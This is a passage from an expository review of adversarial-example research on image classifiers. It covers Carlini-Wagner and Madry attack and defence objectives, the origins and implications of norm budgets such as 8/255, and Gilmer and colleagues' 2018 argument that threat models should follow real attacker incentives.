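minimise D(x, x + δ) subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ,

where t is the chosen wrong label and D is the L0, L2 or L∞ distance. The condition on the label is hard to handle, because the label jumps from one class to another and gives a gradient method nothing to follow. They therefore replaced it with a function f that falls smoothly as the attack gets closer to success, and minimised D + c·f for a suitable constant c.

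Carlini and Wagner's preferred f uses the network's raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities. It is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class t, or zero if t already scores highest. If an image's highest score is 9, for "7", and the attacker's target, "1", scores 4, then f is 5. Once "1" has the highest score, f is zero and only the size of the change matters. Carlini and Wagner tried seven such functions and found that the worst needed changes about three times as large as the best. The worst was the loss that earlier papers had most often suggested, so networks had looked more robust in those papers than they were.

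Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and did not say which of the three was best. They used these three because earlier attacks and defences had. Their narrow definition excluded audio, made by other researchers, that phones obey as spoken commands but people do not recognise as speech. Carlini and Wagner describe how such audio could send a phone to a malicious website, but add in a footnote that it is not strictly an adversarial example because it does not resemble the original input.

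### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined attack and defence in one formula:

min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of a network with parameters θ on the altered input. The label y belongs to the original x, so the formula has label copying built in.
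- The maximum over δ ∈ S is the attacker's move, the most damaging change in the permitted set S.
- E is the average over inputs and labels drawn from the distribution D, which here stands for the source of the data. The attacker does not choose x.
- The minimum over θ is the defender's move, which is to train the network so that this average is as low as possible.

Mądry and colleagues trace this min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on it from 1939. Globerson and Roweis had trained their classifier in the same way in 2006, with S allowing the deletion of up to K features. Mądry and colleagues applied the form to deep networks, where neither the maximum nor the minimum can be solved exactly. They approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the ball and takes many small fast-gradient steps. Whenever a step leaves the ball,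 it moves the image back to the nearest point inside.

In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017), Madry et al. argue that if ρ, the average loss under the worst permitted change to each input, is close to zero, no permitted change will fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody can compute ρ exactly. To test their search for the worst changes, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. They compared an attacker who relies on gradients to the attacker in cryptography whose computing time is polynomially bounded.

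The comparison is loose, because the cryptographic limit allows an attacker any efficient method, while the limit to gradients allows only the methods that machine learning researchers mostly use. Mądry and colleagues accept that the ball may contain isolated points with a much higher loss. An attacker who found one without using gradients would still succeed.

### The reported score

Defence papers usually report a simpler quantity than ρ, which Gilmer and colleagues write as

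E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ 1( f(x + δ_adv) ≠ y ) ].

The symbol 1(·) equals 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right, and δ_adv is the worst change that the search found. The result is the average error over test inputs, and robust accuracy is one minus this error. Robust accuracy takes the worst case within each ball and averages over the balls, so it measures how often a random input is safe but does not guarantee that any particular input is safe.

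An imperfect search can only make this score too high. Suppose a network gets 9,000 of 10,000 test images right, and the search finds changes that make it misclassify 3,000 of those. The reported robust accuracy is 60%. If the search missed such changes for another 1,000 images, the true figure is 50%. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, but a defender would want a lower bound.

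Mądry and colleagues' results show how much the search matters. The table gives the accuracy of two networks, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Search | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 (CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
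| Projected gradient, 100 steps from 20 starts (MNIST) or 20 steps (CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network with only a single-step attack would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points. Mądry and colleagues also point to an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must give the grey image one label, so it can be right for only one class.

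Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network to imitate the first one's probabilities, failed for a similar reason. Its designers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that it inflated the inputs to the network's last step, which made the existing attack fail. They changed the attack to scale those inputs down, made two other minor changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images. Their later attacks succeeded on every image. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, Carlini and his co-authors had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported.

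### What the standard rules left out

Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that followed the standard rules, often without stating them. Three parts of the older threat models had disappeared.

The norm-ball rule left out the attacker's cost. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer weighed the cost of altering a message against the gain from having it delivered. A norm ball instead allows any change up to a fixed limit at no cost and rules out anything larger. Papers sometimes still used the word "cost" for the size of a change. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, describes the L∞ limit as a way to control "the cost of attacking", though it limits only how much each pixel can change.

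Under the standard rules, the attacker also had to start from a random test image instead of choosing a starting point. Barreno and colleagues had earlier distinguished a spammer who needs to deliver one particular message from one who is content to deliver any. Starting from a random test image may have begun as a convenience. Papernot and colleagues write that they took their starting digits from the dataset "for convenience" and that any input would do. Their taxonomy still included fooling images, meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as an object, which need no starting image.

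The standard rule also left out repeated play. The defender publishes one fixed model and the attacker responds, without the further rounds that Dalvi and colleagues had simulated. Gilmer and colleagues complain that many papers on detecting attacks did not even say whether the attacker could respond to the detector.

Biggio and Roli attribute much of this to two literatures that developed separately. They count more than 150 papers on countermeasures and related questions in two years, and object that a growing number of papers date the field from 2014, ten years too late. They say that researchers on deep networks rediscovered iterated gradient attacks and the use of a substitute model to attack one the attacker cannot inspect, both of which Biggio's group had published in 2013. Biggio and Roli have a stake in who came first, but the reference lists largely support them. Mądry and colleagues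 cite Wald but none of the spam-filter papers. The separation was not complete, since Papernot and colleagues knew the older work.

Biggio and Roli's more important objection is to the idea that an adversarial example should be as close as possible to the original. The smallest change that causes a misclassification measures how sensitive a network is. But an attacker who may make changes up to some limit has no reason to stop at the smallest, and will prefer the one that makes the network most confidently wrong. Biggio and Roli would therefore set a limit, find the most damaging change within it, and repeat the test at increasing limits to draw a security evaluation curve.

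Mądry and colleagues had already largely adopted this position, since they maximised loss over a fixed set of perturbations, S, and plotted accuracy at several budgets. S can be any set of permitted changes, including additions to a malicious PDF that leave it working. They chose the L∞ ball because others had recently studied it as a natural notion of small changes to images, and they left better measures of similarity to future research.

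## How 8/255 and other budgets were chosen, and what they imply

Anyone who defines security with a norm ball has to pick its radius, or budget. Research on images often uses 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 and 16/255 on ImageNet (a large set of photographs in a thousand classes), and 0.5 for L2 distance. A budget can stand for three different claims: that people cannot see the change, that the change never alters the true class, or that a real attacker could do no more. These claims need different evidence, and one may hold for a given budget when another does not.

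### Where the numbers came from

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used a different budget for each dataset. They chose 0.007 for ImageNet based on the precision of stored pixels, and 0.25 for MNIST because the digits are almost purely black and white. They gave no reason for choosing 0.1 for CIFAR-10, whose images they rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

Their choice of norm also drew an early objection. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls L∞ "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", because how large a change looks to a person also depends on how many pixels it affects. The paper treats this as a technical point of little practical importance. That was fair for a study of why adversarial examples exist, but the choice of norm matters more when it determines which attacks count.

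The limit of 16/255 on ImageNet does have a stated reason. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with budgets from 2 to 128 brightness levels, each 1/255 of the range. At the largest budgets, the single-step attack made the images unrecognisable even to people. They then kept to 16 levels or fewer because, they said, people see such changes only as slight noise, if at all, and because attacks within that limit already caused many errors. They cite no test on viewers for the claim about noise. The success of the attacks is a good reason for an experimenter to stop at 16, but an attacker can still use a larger budget.

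Google Brain made budgets of this size a contest rule at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps at random and passed it to the attacking programs. Their software then moved any image outside the ball to the nearest point within it. The final round had 156 attacks, 107 defences and 5,000 images, too many combinations for anyone to check by eye. The paper's account of the rules gives no reason for the four values. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a later paper on generating attacks, says the limit keeps the distortions "visually imperceptible", which is a stronger claim than saying the noise is slight.

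Mądry and colleagues used budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in 2017. They write that the set of permitted perturbations should capture perceptual similarity, but they give no reason for either number in the body of the paper.

On MNIST, 0.3 is close to the largest budget at which Mądry and colleagues' training method works. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the network with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. Its accuracy on attacked digits was 91.14% at 0.3 and 11.35% at 0.4. At 0.4, its accuracy on unaltered digits was also 11.35%, the score a network gets by answering "1" to every test image. An attacker needs a budget of 0.5 to turn every digit into the same grey, so the collapse at 0.4 probably came from the training method, not from the task being impossible. These results don't show why Mądry and colleagues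 chose 0.3.

The MNIST budget of 0.3 is also easier to resist than its size suggests. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their network had learned to threshold pixels. If a network treats everything below 0.5 as black and everything above as white, a change of 0.3 to a fully black or white pixel has no effect. Thresholding a photograph this way would discard information, because intermediate brightness matters. High robust accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 is therefore poor evidence that the same method will protect a classifier of photographs.

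*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses several of these numbers in a public ranking of defences. The budgets are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. The paper takes "thresholds ε established in the literature" and says they were chosen so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. Mądry and colleagues had not argued this for 8/255, and Croce and colleagues give no separate argument for 0.5 or 4/255.

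Every entry in the ranking is tested with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The organisers exclude randomised defences and defences that mainly obstruct gradient searches, because no standard test is reliable for them. In the ranking printed in their paper, the leading CIFAR-10 entry is a network from March 2021 that classified 92.23% of ordinary images correctly and 66.56% of images under attack at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network had reached 45.8% in 2017, against a weaker attack. Nobody could have measured that progress without a common budget. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) also say that norm limits make comparisons between attacks and models reproducible.

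*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on faster training methods, still uses 8/255 as its example of a fixed budget and describes a side effect of training with one. A network trained on single-step attacks of a fixed size may learn to resist changes of particular sizes but remain vulnerable to smaller ones. In one such network, accuracy against a single-step attack fell sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, even though the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. A network can therefore score well against one attack at the chosen budget and still fail against much smaller changes.

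### What 8/255 permits

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Under the usual budget, each value may move by 8/255, about 0.031 of the full range, in either direction. If all of them move by the full amount, the altered image lies at a corner of the ball, and its L2 distance from the original is

(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74.

This is 3.5 times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Most of the 17³⁰⁷² images in the ball are also outside that budget. A random image from the ball typically lies at an L2 distance of about 1.06 from the original, ignoring values too close to black or white to move the full distance.

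With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can move a single value by 127 steps, almost 16 times the L∞ limit. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the image, each value can move by only about 2.3 steps. Neither ball contains the other, so a defence can do well under one budget and badly under the other.

The same arithmetic shows that the L∞ figure alone conveys little about the total size of a change. The table uses ImageNet photographs at a common size of 224 × 224 pixels.

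| Dataset and L∞ budget | Values per image | Largest change to one value, in steps | L2 distance to a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 784 | 76 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3,072 | 8 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 150,528 | 4 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 150,528 | 16 | 24.3 |

The ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows half as much change per value as the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. But an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values, so the corner of its L∞ ball is 3.5 times as far from the original image in L2. The difference is larger still in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account of adversarial examples, because the effect on a linear model's score grows in proportion to the number of values, while the L2 distance grows with its square root. If the weights have the same average magnitude, an attacker with 4/255 on ImageNet could move the score 24.5 times as far as one with 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

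### Whether people notice the change

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested the claim that these perturbations are invisible. They recruited 330 people online and asked them to pick out altered photographs of birds. Each person saw 50 images, consisting of ten photographs in five versions (the original and attacked versions at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255). Participants spotted most of the alterations at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255, but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255.

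The conditions made detection easier than it would be for, say, a moderator glancing at uploaded photographs. Participants had seen examples of altered images beforehand and knew what to look for, four in five of the images were altered, and each bird appeared several times. The images were 224 pixels wide, so the rates may not carry over to CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with calling 8/255, let alone 16/255, imperceptible on photographs of ordinary size.

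Redgrave and Czajka suggest that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice for a truly successful attack, and that robustness at small budgets matters more. They have a stake in this conclusion, because their own training method does best at small budgets. Their argument also applies mainly where a person looks at the inputs. But their measurements show how much accuracy under attack depends on the budget. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for networks with ordinary training and for networks they trained by Mądry and colleagues' method at 8/255.

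| Images and training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.6% | 37.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's method | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| Birds, ordinary | 73.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Birds, Mądry's method | 34.6% | 27.8% | 22.2% | 13.4% | 4.6% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry's method loses less than eight points of accuracy at budgets at which most people in the survey missed the changes, and almost 40 points at 8/255. On photographs of 200 similar bird species, the same training cuts accuracy on unaltered images by more than half and leaves almost none at 8/255.

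Which defence performs best can also depend on the budget. Redgrave and Czajka's method leaves the most important pixels of each training image untouched. On CIFAR-10 it scored 81.3% at 1/255, slightly better than Mądry's method, but 36.5% at 8/255, nine points worse than Mądry's. A buyer who cares about invisible changes would therefore choose a different network from a researcher who follows the standard ranking.

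### Whether the true class survives

Label copying requires only that every image in the ball keeps the class of the original. The change can be visible, since a photograph of a bird with obvious noise still shows a bird.

This requires images of different classes to lie more than 2ε apart, so that the balls around them don't overlap. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, they must be more than 0.6 apart in L∞. Goodfellow (2018), in the lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of different digits under several norms, leaving out 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair in L0 was a 3 and a 7, which differed in 63 pixels. The closest in L1 was a 7 and a 9, at a distance of 19.9. These two pairs were 1.0 and 0.996 apart in L∞, where the maximum is 1.

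L2 separates the digits less well than L∞. The same 7 and 9 were only 3.21 apart in L2, while the corners of the L∞ ball of radius 0.3 are at an L2 distance of 8.4 from its centre, so an L2 ball large enough to include those corners would also include real digits of another class. This is the best argument for preferring L∞ when a program has to copy labels from original images to perturbed ones, and it doesn't depend on what attackers do. On CIFAR-10, two L∞ balls of radius 8/255 overlap only if none of the images' 3,072 values differs by more than 16/255, which is very unlikely for photographs of two different things.

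Mądry and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested their MNIST network against L2 attacks. Their gradient search found no errors even at a budget of 4.5, which they judged large enough to change the true label. Goodfellow's 9 lies within that distance of the 7, so a network with a perfect score at 4.5 would have to label the 9 as a 7. They concluded that their network was unlikely to be that robust, and an attack that did not use gradients showed that it was far more fragile.

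The distances between images in a dataset don't show what the other images in each ball look like. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested this in online studies with MNIST and CIFAR-10, using norms and limits from earlier papers. Participants often classified some altered images as different digits or objects from their originals, even though the alterations were within those limits. In an earlier study by Papernot and colleagues, volunteers correctly read about 90% of moderately altered digits. The findings are compatible, because most altered images can keep their class while others within the same limit lose it. But label copying assumes that every image within the limit keeps its original's class, and researchers later designed attacks to find exceptions.

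### Whether attackers keep to the limit

Whether a real attacker would have to stay inside the Lp ball depends on the application. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), which covers data such as network traffic, describes Lp norms as either a stand-in for human perception or "some arbitrary limitation on adversarial capabilities". Its experiments add limits based on the feature values observed in each class of traffic, so an attacker who stays within them produces traffic that resembles known behaviour. The 8/255 budget has no comparable basis as a limit on what an attacker can do to an image.

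Harmless-looking changes outside the ball are easy to find. If a 32 × 32 image has a black left half and a white right half, shifting its content one pixel to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black. This changes 96 colour values by the full 255 steps, almost 32 times the L∞ budget. The L2 size of the change is √96 ≈ 9.8, about 20 times the usual L2 budget, but the picture still shows the same thing. Brightening a whole photograph by nine steps also breaks the L∞ limit.

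Mądry's laboratory invited researchers to attack its defended MNIST network, on condition that no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen attacked the network without keeping to that limit. Their method minimises a mixture of the L1 and L2 sizes of the change, so it tends to change a few pixels by a large amount. They designed the images against three undefended networks and then tried them on the defended one. At the setting they chose for comparing appearances, the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.8, and 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. A stronger setting raised success to 94.5%.

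Sharma and Chen judged that these images had little visible distortion and that projected gradient descent left obvious noise even at 0.3. They showed sample images but ran no user study. Their changes were also not small in the L1 norm, averaging 19.19 at the weaker setting, almost the distance of 19.9 between Goodfellow's 7 and 9. Their result shows that the 0.3 limit excludes effective attacks, but it is weaker evidence that all of those attacks would cause little visible distortion.

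Attacks within the same norm limit can also look very different. Shirian and colleagues fixed the L1 budget and then capped how much an attack could change any one value. Without this cap, attacks tend to concentrate the budget on a few values. With caps of 32/255 or less, attacks on ordinary networks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate over 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, while the median size of the largest change fell by 80%. Concentrated and widely spread changes of similar L1 size therefore fooled the networks about as often.

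Croce and colleagues call robustness to small Lp changes "a necessary but not sufficient notion". The shifted picture shows that it is not sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on how the attacker delivers the input. The ball contains changes that an attacker could make by uploading an image file, where every pixel value can be set exactly, but an attacker who puts a printed picture in front of a camera lacks that control because lighting, angle and distance all affect the recorded values. In their 2016 study, Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images and photographed them with a phone. A large fraction still fooled the classifier, although the photographs would almost never have stayed within 16/255 of the original files.

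## The 2018 argument that rules should follow real threats

In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, four researchers at Google Brain and one at Princeton, argued that the standard rules did not describe any security problem people had. They had looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing case. One of the five, Ian Goodfellow, had helped popularize the norm ball with a 2014 paper.

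"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" criticises only defence papers that claim to improve security. It exempts studies that use small perturbations to understand neural networks, as well as much of the older work on spam, malware and network intrusion. One of the exempted spam papers uses an L0 limit, but gives a realistic reason for it.

Gilmer and colleagues want a threat model to be precise, to take the attacker's goals from real systems, and to allow no practical attack or defence that always wins. They also think anyone who studies a set of rules as a security problem should be able to give at least one convincing example of where those rules apply. The encryption game has such an example even for its oddest restriction, that the two messages must be the same length.

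### Five limits on the attacker's input

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by whether they choose their own starting point and by what their final input must preserve.

| Constraint | Starting point | Requirement for the final input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A randomly drawn input | Nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A randomly drawn input | It keeps the content of the original | Pirated boxing match |
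| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It seems genuine to a person | Command hidden in an advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain kind of content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view match to people who have not paid, while a model compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. The fight must remain watchable, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person must likewise make sure the pictures still clearly show the victim, but the people who see them are bystanders with no reason to help the attacker.

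The voice assistant example needs more assumptions. An attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement to make a home device unlock a door or buy something. The sound has to seem innocent only if someone is in the room to hear it and the device does not confirm the command aloud. If nobody is listening, the attacker can play any noise, so the input is unconstrained.

In a better example of a non-suspicious input, a group of people banned from a building wants to get any one member inside. Cameras compare visitors with a list of banned faces. Guards check that every visitor's face is visible, but they wouldn't recognize anyone on the list. The group can choose who goes in and what disguise that person wears, as long as the result looks like an ordinary uncovered face. The disguise can change the person's face by any amount, because the guards never see the undisguised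 face.

A content-constrained attacker has to deliver a certain kind of content but is free to choose the item. A spammer can compose an advertising image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. A malware author needs a program that does its damage, and a troll on a social network needs to get some objectionable picture through. A thief with a stolen phone has even more freedom, since anything that unlocks the phone will do. Gilmer and colleagues cite successful attacks on the iPhone X's face recognition. The thief may still have to build a physical mask, but Gilmer and colleagues treat such practical limits separately because they can arise under any of the five constraints.

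Attackers may sometimes prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny and may work longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different input. A cost on visible changes, like the costs in Dalvi and colleagues' spam model, would describe this preference better than a fixed limit.

The standard rules come closest to the indistinguishable case, but they fit it badly. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of images by Wang and Bovik that are all the same L2 distance from one photograph, although some look far more different from it than others. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to check, and no norm measures either.

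### The usual motivating examples

Gilmer and colleagues next examined five scenarios that researchers had used to motivate work on adversarial examples. For each one, they asked whether the standard rules fitted and whether an attacker with the stated goal would use a perturbation when simpler methods were available.

In the stop sign attack, the attacker alters a sign so that self-driving cars misread it. The attacker doesn't need to be subtle, and the alterations in one well-known demonstration were plainly visible. It would be easier to put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle. Designers of self-driving cars already have to plan for missing or blown-over signs and for pedestrians with road signs printed on their shirts. Carlini and colleagues, including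 Goodfellow, still listed road signs among their examples in 2019, but conceded in a footnote that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

At least two defence papers allowed the attacker to change only a few of the features that a malware detector extracts from a randomly chosen malicious file. Real malware authors write their own files and can change the code in any way that keeps it working. Some already produce polymorphic viruses, which encrypt their harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it.

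One frequently cited attack on face recognition used glasses to get the wearer identified as someone else. If the attacker wants to impersonate an authorised person at a checkpoint with a guard, a good prosthetic disguise is better, because it can fool the guard as well as the system. If the guard doesn't compare faces, the attacker only needs to avoid looking suspicious.

**Licence plates.** A driver alters a plate so that traffic cameras misread it. The driver has a reason to keep the plate looking normal, in case the police stop the car. But people can review the photographs, and anyone who wrongly receives a ticket can contest it. A spray that causes glare, a retractable cover or fake mud would hide the number from human reviewers too.

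**Cheques.** The attacker alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A bank teller who looks at the image will see the mismatch, so the bank will reverse the payment sooner than it would after a traditional forgery. Traditional forgery may therefore work better for the attacker.

The audit is persuasive about these five cases, but it relies mainly on reasoning about incentives. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches and do not claim to know all the relevant facts about the systems involved. Researchers later collected more systematic evidence about real attacks. The audit also does not rule out that a suitable application exists, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that one may emerge.

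Some safety engineers adopted the argument. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, uses it to question pointwise robustness, the property that a classifier's label stays constant near a given input. According to the notes, it is unclear what assurance, if any, an analysis of this property would give, because the attackers it assumes do not behave realistically.

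### Attacks without a perturbation

Under the standard rules, the attacker receives a random test image and may change it. In a test set attack, the attacker submits the image unchanged and hopes that the model gets it wrong. If the model gets it right, the attacker tries another. Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed was vulnerable to this attack because each misclassified some test images.

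Many defences also increase test error, which makes the attack easier. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network misclassified 6.4% of unaltered images, and a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method misclassified 16.1%. An attacker drawing images at random would need about 16 attempts on average to find an error in the ordinary network and about 6 in the defended one. The chance of finding an error within ten attempts is 48% for the ordinary network and 83% for the defended one.

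How much this attack matters in practice depends on what the attacker wants and how many attempts they get. A troll who is satisfied with posting any prohibited picture can keep uploading new ones, but someone who needs to post one particular picture gains nothing when the model misses a different one. However, a social network might ban the troll after the first blocked upload.

Gilmer and colleagues used "Not Hotdog", a phone app that reports whether a picture shows a hot dog, as an everyday example. They searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled it and reproduced several, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The people who posted these pictures presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning and had not seen the app's internals.

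Ordinary errors and errors near a given input may also share a cause. In earlier work on one synthetic dataset, Gilmer and others proved that even a small test error implies that randomly drawn inputs lie close to errors. An attacker could reliably find errors even when the test error was below one in 100 million. Nobody had shown an equally tight link for photographs. If one exists, a defence would have to greatly reduce its test error to become much more robust to L2 changes. Most of the surveyed defences for images did not reduce it that much.

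### A defended network outside its norm ball

Gilmer and colleagues also tested how well a network that scores strongly under the standard rules resists a less restricted attacker. They chose Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which no one had broken within its L∞ budget of 0.3 despite many attempts. Their attacker could make changes of any size as long as the digit stayed recognisable. This attacker represented a person trying to get an intimate picture past a social network's filter.

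One attack changed only the background of each image. The foreground was every pixel within two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, of a pixel brighter than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's accuracy fell to 0%.

Another attack added a line at a random angle and tried new lines until the network made an error. It used no information about the network's parameters, design or training data, and needed a median of 6 queries. If all digits were equally vulnerable, about one line in nine would have worked.

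These results don't break the defence, which claimed robustness only within 0.3, and Gilmer and colleagues expected the defence to fail against these attacks. More importantly, a larger budget would not solve the problem, because a norm ball large enough to contain these changes would also contain digits of other classes, which would rule out label copying. The evidence is limited because Gilmer and colleagues relied on the design of the attacks to keep the digits readable and reported no test with human readers. MNIST digits are also a crude substitute for photographs on a social network.

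Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about the paper, compares norm-ball research to looking for a lost key only under a streetlight. Its author would first prepare for internet trolls trying all sorts of stupid things, and then for a sophisticated attacker who manipulates the network.

### Goodfellow's dissent and the break-even rate

Most of the group concluded that researchers should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it increases the test error. They reasoned that a classifier that misclassifies a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagreed in a separate subsection.

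He argued that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. The frequency of errors on ordinary inputs matters when there is no attacker, but an attacker also cares whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which computes one altered image from each original. Together, these altered images occupy zero volume in the space of possible inputs, yet most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability. A defence could therefore remove the errors attackers find most easily while adding others elsewhere.

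This is a good objection to measuring security by volume, but the test set attack still matters because an attacker who can easily submit many ordinary inputs benefits from a higher test error. Goodfellow proposes accounting for both kinds of input by estimating the conditions in which a model will operate, since it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

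Suppose a share q of inputs comes from attackers. If a model's accuracy is A on ordinary inputs and R on attacked ones, its overall accuracy is

(1 − q)A + qR.

A defence that lowers A by a and raises R by r breaks even when (1 − q)a = qr, which gives

q = a / (a + r).

For example, a defence that lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 26 under attack breaks even when attacks make up 2/28, or about 7.1%, of inputs. Goodfellow illustrated his approach with a plot in which adversarial logit pairing, a new defence, also broke even with an undefended network at 7.1%. To justify using such a defence, an operator would have to expect at least that share of inputs to come from attackers using the kind of attack in the test. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, but blocking an important email usually does more harm than letting spam through.

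Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had proposed the defence four months earlier in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). During training, the method penalises a network for differences between the logits, or raw scores, it gives an original image and the attacked version. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered images was 72%. They described the norm ball as a simplified task that suits benchmarks, and said their defence was not enough to secure a real system.

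### A refuted claim and hardness inversion

Later in July 2018, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye) tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Kannan and colleagues had used attacks of up to ten steps, while Engstrom and colleagues ran projected gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. With the same budget of 16/255, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

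The released model has no break-even point. Its accuracy under attack is 0.6%, no better than the 0.7% that Kannan and colleagues had reported for ordinary training, so no share of attackers would justify losing accuracy on ordinary images.

A second check, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* by Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), was slightly more favorable to the method. It tested another released model, which Kannan and colleagues had adapted to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Giving the attack more steps, larger steps and 100 random starting points reduced the model's accuracy under attack from 31.8% to 3.6%. The researchers concluded that logit pairing may add some robustness, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed.

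Their figures can also go into the break-even formula. On Tiny ImageNet, adding logit pairing to training that used only attacked images raised accuracy by 0.2 points under attack and lowered it by 4.2 points on unaltered images, so it would improve overall accuracy only if attackers supplied more than 95% of the inputs. On CIFAR-10, a network with logit pairing was 3.4 points more accurate under attack and 2.3 points less accurate on unaltered images than a network trained on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked images, so the break-even rate is about 40%. Even these rates depend on attacks that may have missed errors.

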